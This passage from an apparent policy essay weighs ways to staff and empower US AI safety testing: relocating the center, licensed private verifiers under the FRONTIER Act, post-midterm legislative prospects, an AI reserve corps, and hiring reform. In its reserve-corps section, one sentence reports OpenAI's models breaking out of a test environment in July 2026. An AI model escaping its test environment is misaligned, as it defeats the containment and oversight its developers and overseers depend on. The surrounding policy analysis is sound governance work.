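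H.R. 9363 takes a much smaller step. Under the bill, the commerce secretary "may" study whether to move the center elsewhere within the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there. A secretary who likes the present arrangement could decline to do the study, and a study would not have to consider other departments.

Moving the center would do little to increase its funding or legal power unless Congress added them. It could change who hears the center's findings, though the UK institute had good access to prime ministers even before it moved to the Cabinet Office. The UK move needed no new law, but in the United States, codification could make a later move harder. H.R. 9363 would establish the center in NIST by law, so Congress would probably have to amend that law to move it. Lawmakers who expect to move the center soon therefore have a reason to settle its location before codifying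 it.

A move also has short-term drawbacks. Staff may need new approvals, and the center might have to revise its agreements with companies again. A defense or intelligence agency might also publish less than NIST once did.

### Licensed private auditors

A government that lacks testers could require companies to hire private auditors. The Great American AI Act draft would have moved the center out of NIST and had it license and oversee these auditors. In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of these provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which would have a new under secretary of commerce license the auditors.

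The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a bill that requires some developers of frontier models to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The requirement applies to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier can see the company's unredacted records at any time, and judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

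Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model under a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or a final order lasting up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. The secretary would have to give the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and the company could ask for a rapid hearing. In June 2026, Anthropic received an order that included no explanation. The bill would make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still try to justify an export order on other grounds, such as access by China.

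This would relieve the shortage of legal power and some of the shortage of money, since companies would presumably pay the verifiers. It also avoids writing technical tests into law. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers that flexibility one of the bill's main strengths. But the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and, oddly, the under secretary could raise that threshold by rule but apparently not lower it. If companies learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

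Critics worry most that companies would choose their own verifiers. Suppose five verifiers differ slightly in how much evidence they require before they call a model acceptable. If a company can guess which is the most lenient and hire that one, it only has to meet the lowest of the five standards, even though nobody has cheated. Verifiers who want more business then have a reason to become more lenient too.

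Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the bill, answers that the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work proved inadequate. This is a deterrent, but it depends on someone noticing bad work. A verifier that missed a model's dangerous ability might look competent for years, because most models never cause a disaster. Congress's audit office would also report each year on the verifiers' independence from the industry, which could reveal a pattern of dependence but would not correct it.

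It might be better to stop companies from choosing their evaluators or paying them directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding for evaluators. If companies paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the work, evaluators would not lose clients for being strict. However, companies would then have the most reason to try to influence the clearinghouse.

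Others doubt that audits change much by themselves. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior without other tools. A paper she co-wrote warns of capture and of "regulatory moats" (rules that protect established companies from new competitors). The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September has the weakness Bogen sees in relying on testers alone. It promises outside auditors but, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

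OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, while Anthropic drafted a rival bill with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Under Anthropic's version, only federal judges in Washington could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and the company challenge the decision in court afterwards, which is faster but leaves more to one politician's judgment.

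The government would still need its own testers if it used private auditors. Someone at the Commerce Department would have to decide which auditors to license and whether an urgent warning is right, and those decisions take the same scarce skills as testing. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, that combines continuous testing by government and independent experts with independent audits before a company releases a model.

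### The bills after the midterm elections

The Great American AI Act draft ran to 269 pages and, as a single bill, could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it so that each part would go to the committee responsible for its subject. This sensibly reduced the number of veto points at the start, but someone then has to recombine the parts. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the parts approved by the Science Committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December.

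Democrats then won both houses of Congress. As of early December there was no public sign that the House had voted on H.R. 9363. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, so the 29–0 vote may only show support for a new version. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic cosponsor, could reintroduce it. Lofgren is in line to lead the Science Committee, which improves the chances of a higher authorization, although the appropriators could set a low ceiling again.

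The FRONTIER Act is less settled. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The bill's committee will also have a new chairman, probably Frank Pallone, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*.

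Both bills still need Republican votes. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which by Wiblin's count means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat votes in favor. H.R. 9363 seems the safer of the two, since Kratsios has endorsed codification, while President Trump has rejected the idea that AI needs regulation.

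Wiblin suggests attaching AI measures to legislation that Congress has to pass, as lawmakers are trying to do by adding chip export rules to the annual defense bill. A president finds it harder to veto a whole defense budget over one section. But lawmakers scrutinize each line of a large bill less closely, so a badly drafted clause about the center could pass unnoticed.

### Experts on call

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps, a pool of outside experts whom the government would vet in advance and call up in a crisis, like military reservists. The experts would train together regularly, and the law would protect their pay and their ordinary jobs while they served. The corps could be based in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security, or NIST.

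The reserve is partly a response to the shortage of money. Employing 300 specialists full time at the $195,200 federal pay ceiling would cost about $59 million a year in salaries, while paying 300 reservists at the same rate for two weeks of training would cost about $2.3 million, before vetting and administration. The Institute for Law & AI also argues that people working at AI companies have more current knowledge than permanent officials could maintain, because the technology changes so fast.

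The reserve would also let the government finish hiring and security clearances before a crisis, when delay does less harm, so that it could call people up within days. Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and each has a drawback. One excludes staff on loan from for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers. Another admits outside consultants but forbids them to do the work of regular employees. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest levels can take more than a year.

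Conflicts of interest are harder to solve in advance. Many AI experts own shares or options in their employers, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. In the worst cases, the people who know most about a problem will work for the company that caused it. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI's engineers would have been the most useful reservists but also the least independent, and the company would have wanted to keep them at work. A reserve needs experts from several companies and universities so that the government can leave out those with a direct stake.

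Congress would have to approve the job protections and the money, and it could weaken the corps by cutting its training budget in a quiet year. Agencies could take smaller steps without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that they list the skills and clearances of their existing staff and put outside experts on retainer through "zero-hour" contracts. The US center's agreements with five testing suppliers are already somewhat similar, since NIST can place orders under them without a new competition.

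### Changing the rules for everyone

Every strategy so far leaves most of the government unchanged. Westgarth calls the British system "locally 'hackable' but globally broken" and treats the success of inside tactics as evidence against the system, because nobody should need a summit or a well-placed friend to get a good project approved. Jennifer Pahlka, Nicholas Bagley and like-minded reformers want governments to remove unnecessary procedure at its source, which would help teams without a powerful sponsor.

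Repealing some rules would help AI safety institutions a great deal. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that American agencies accept one another's security clearances, run their separate checks on a recruit at the same time, use interim clearances more often and ask about drug use over a shorter period. A testing body cannot make these changes itself because other agencies control the rules. Congress has also tried to improve hiring in general through the Chance to Compete Act of 2024, which moves federal agencies away from applicants' self-ratings and toward tests of skill.

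Repeal is slow, however, and it can't remove "folk law," the rules that no legislature ever passed, which cause much of the rigidity that Pahlka describes. Someone managers trust would have to tell them repeatedly that they may stop following these rules. Auditors would have to change too, because officials will keep filling in an old form if they expect an inspector to ask for it. Shortening the hiring process also wouldn't help managers choose better candidates, because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, they often lack the technical knowledge to recognize a good AI specialist.

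Defenders of civil service protections raise a different objection, that some of the rules restrain politicians. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to move career officials who influence policy into a category with weaker protection against dismissal. Supporters of such changes argue that elected leaders need staff who will carry out their policies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of AI safety. Such experts are easier to keep if a president cannot remove them for an unwelcome finding.

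What happened to Burns, and to probationary staff at NIST and the cybersecurity agency in 2025, supports the argument for protecting staff from dismissal. Few of the delays in the purchases and appointments described earlier came from rules that protect existing staff. Legislators could therefore shorten competitions, vetting and purchasing while keeping or strengthening protection against political dismissal. Managers would then need a workable way to remove poor performers, since an institution that hires quickly will make more hiring mistakes.
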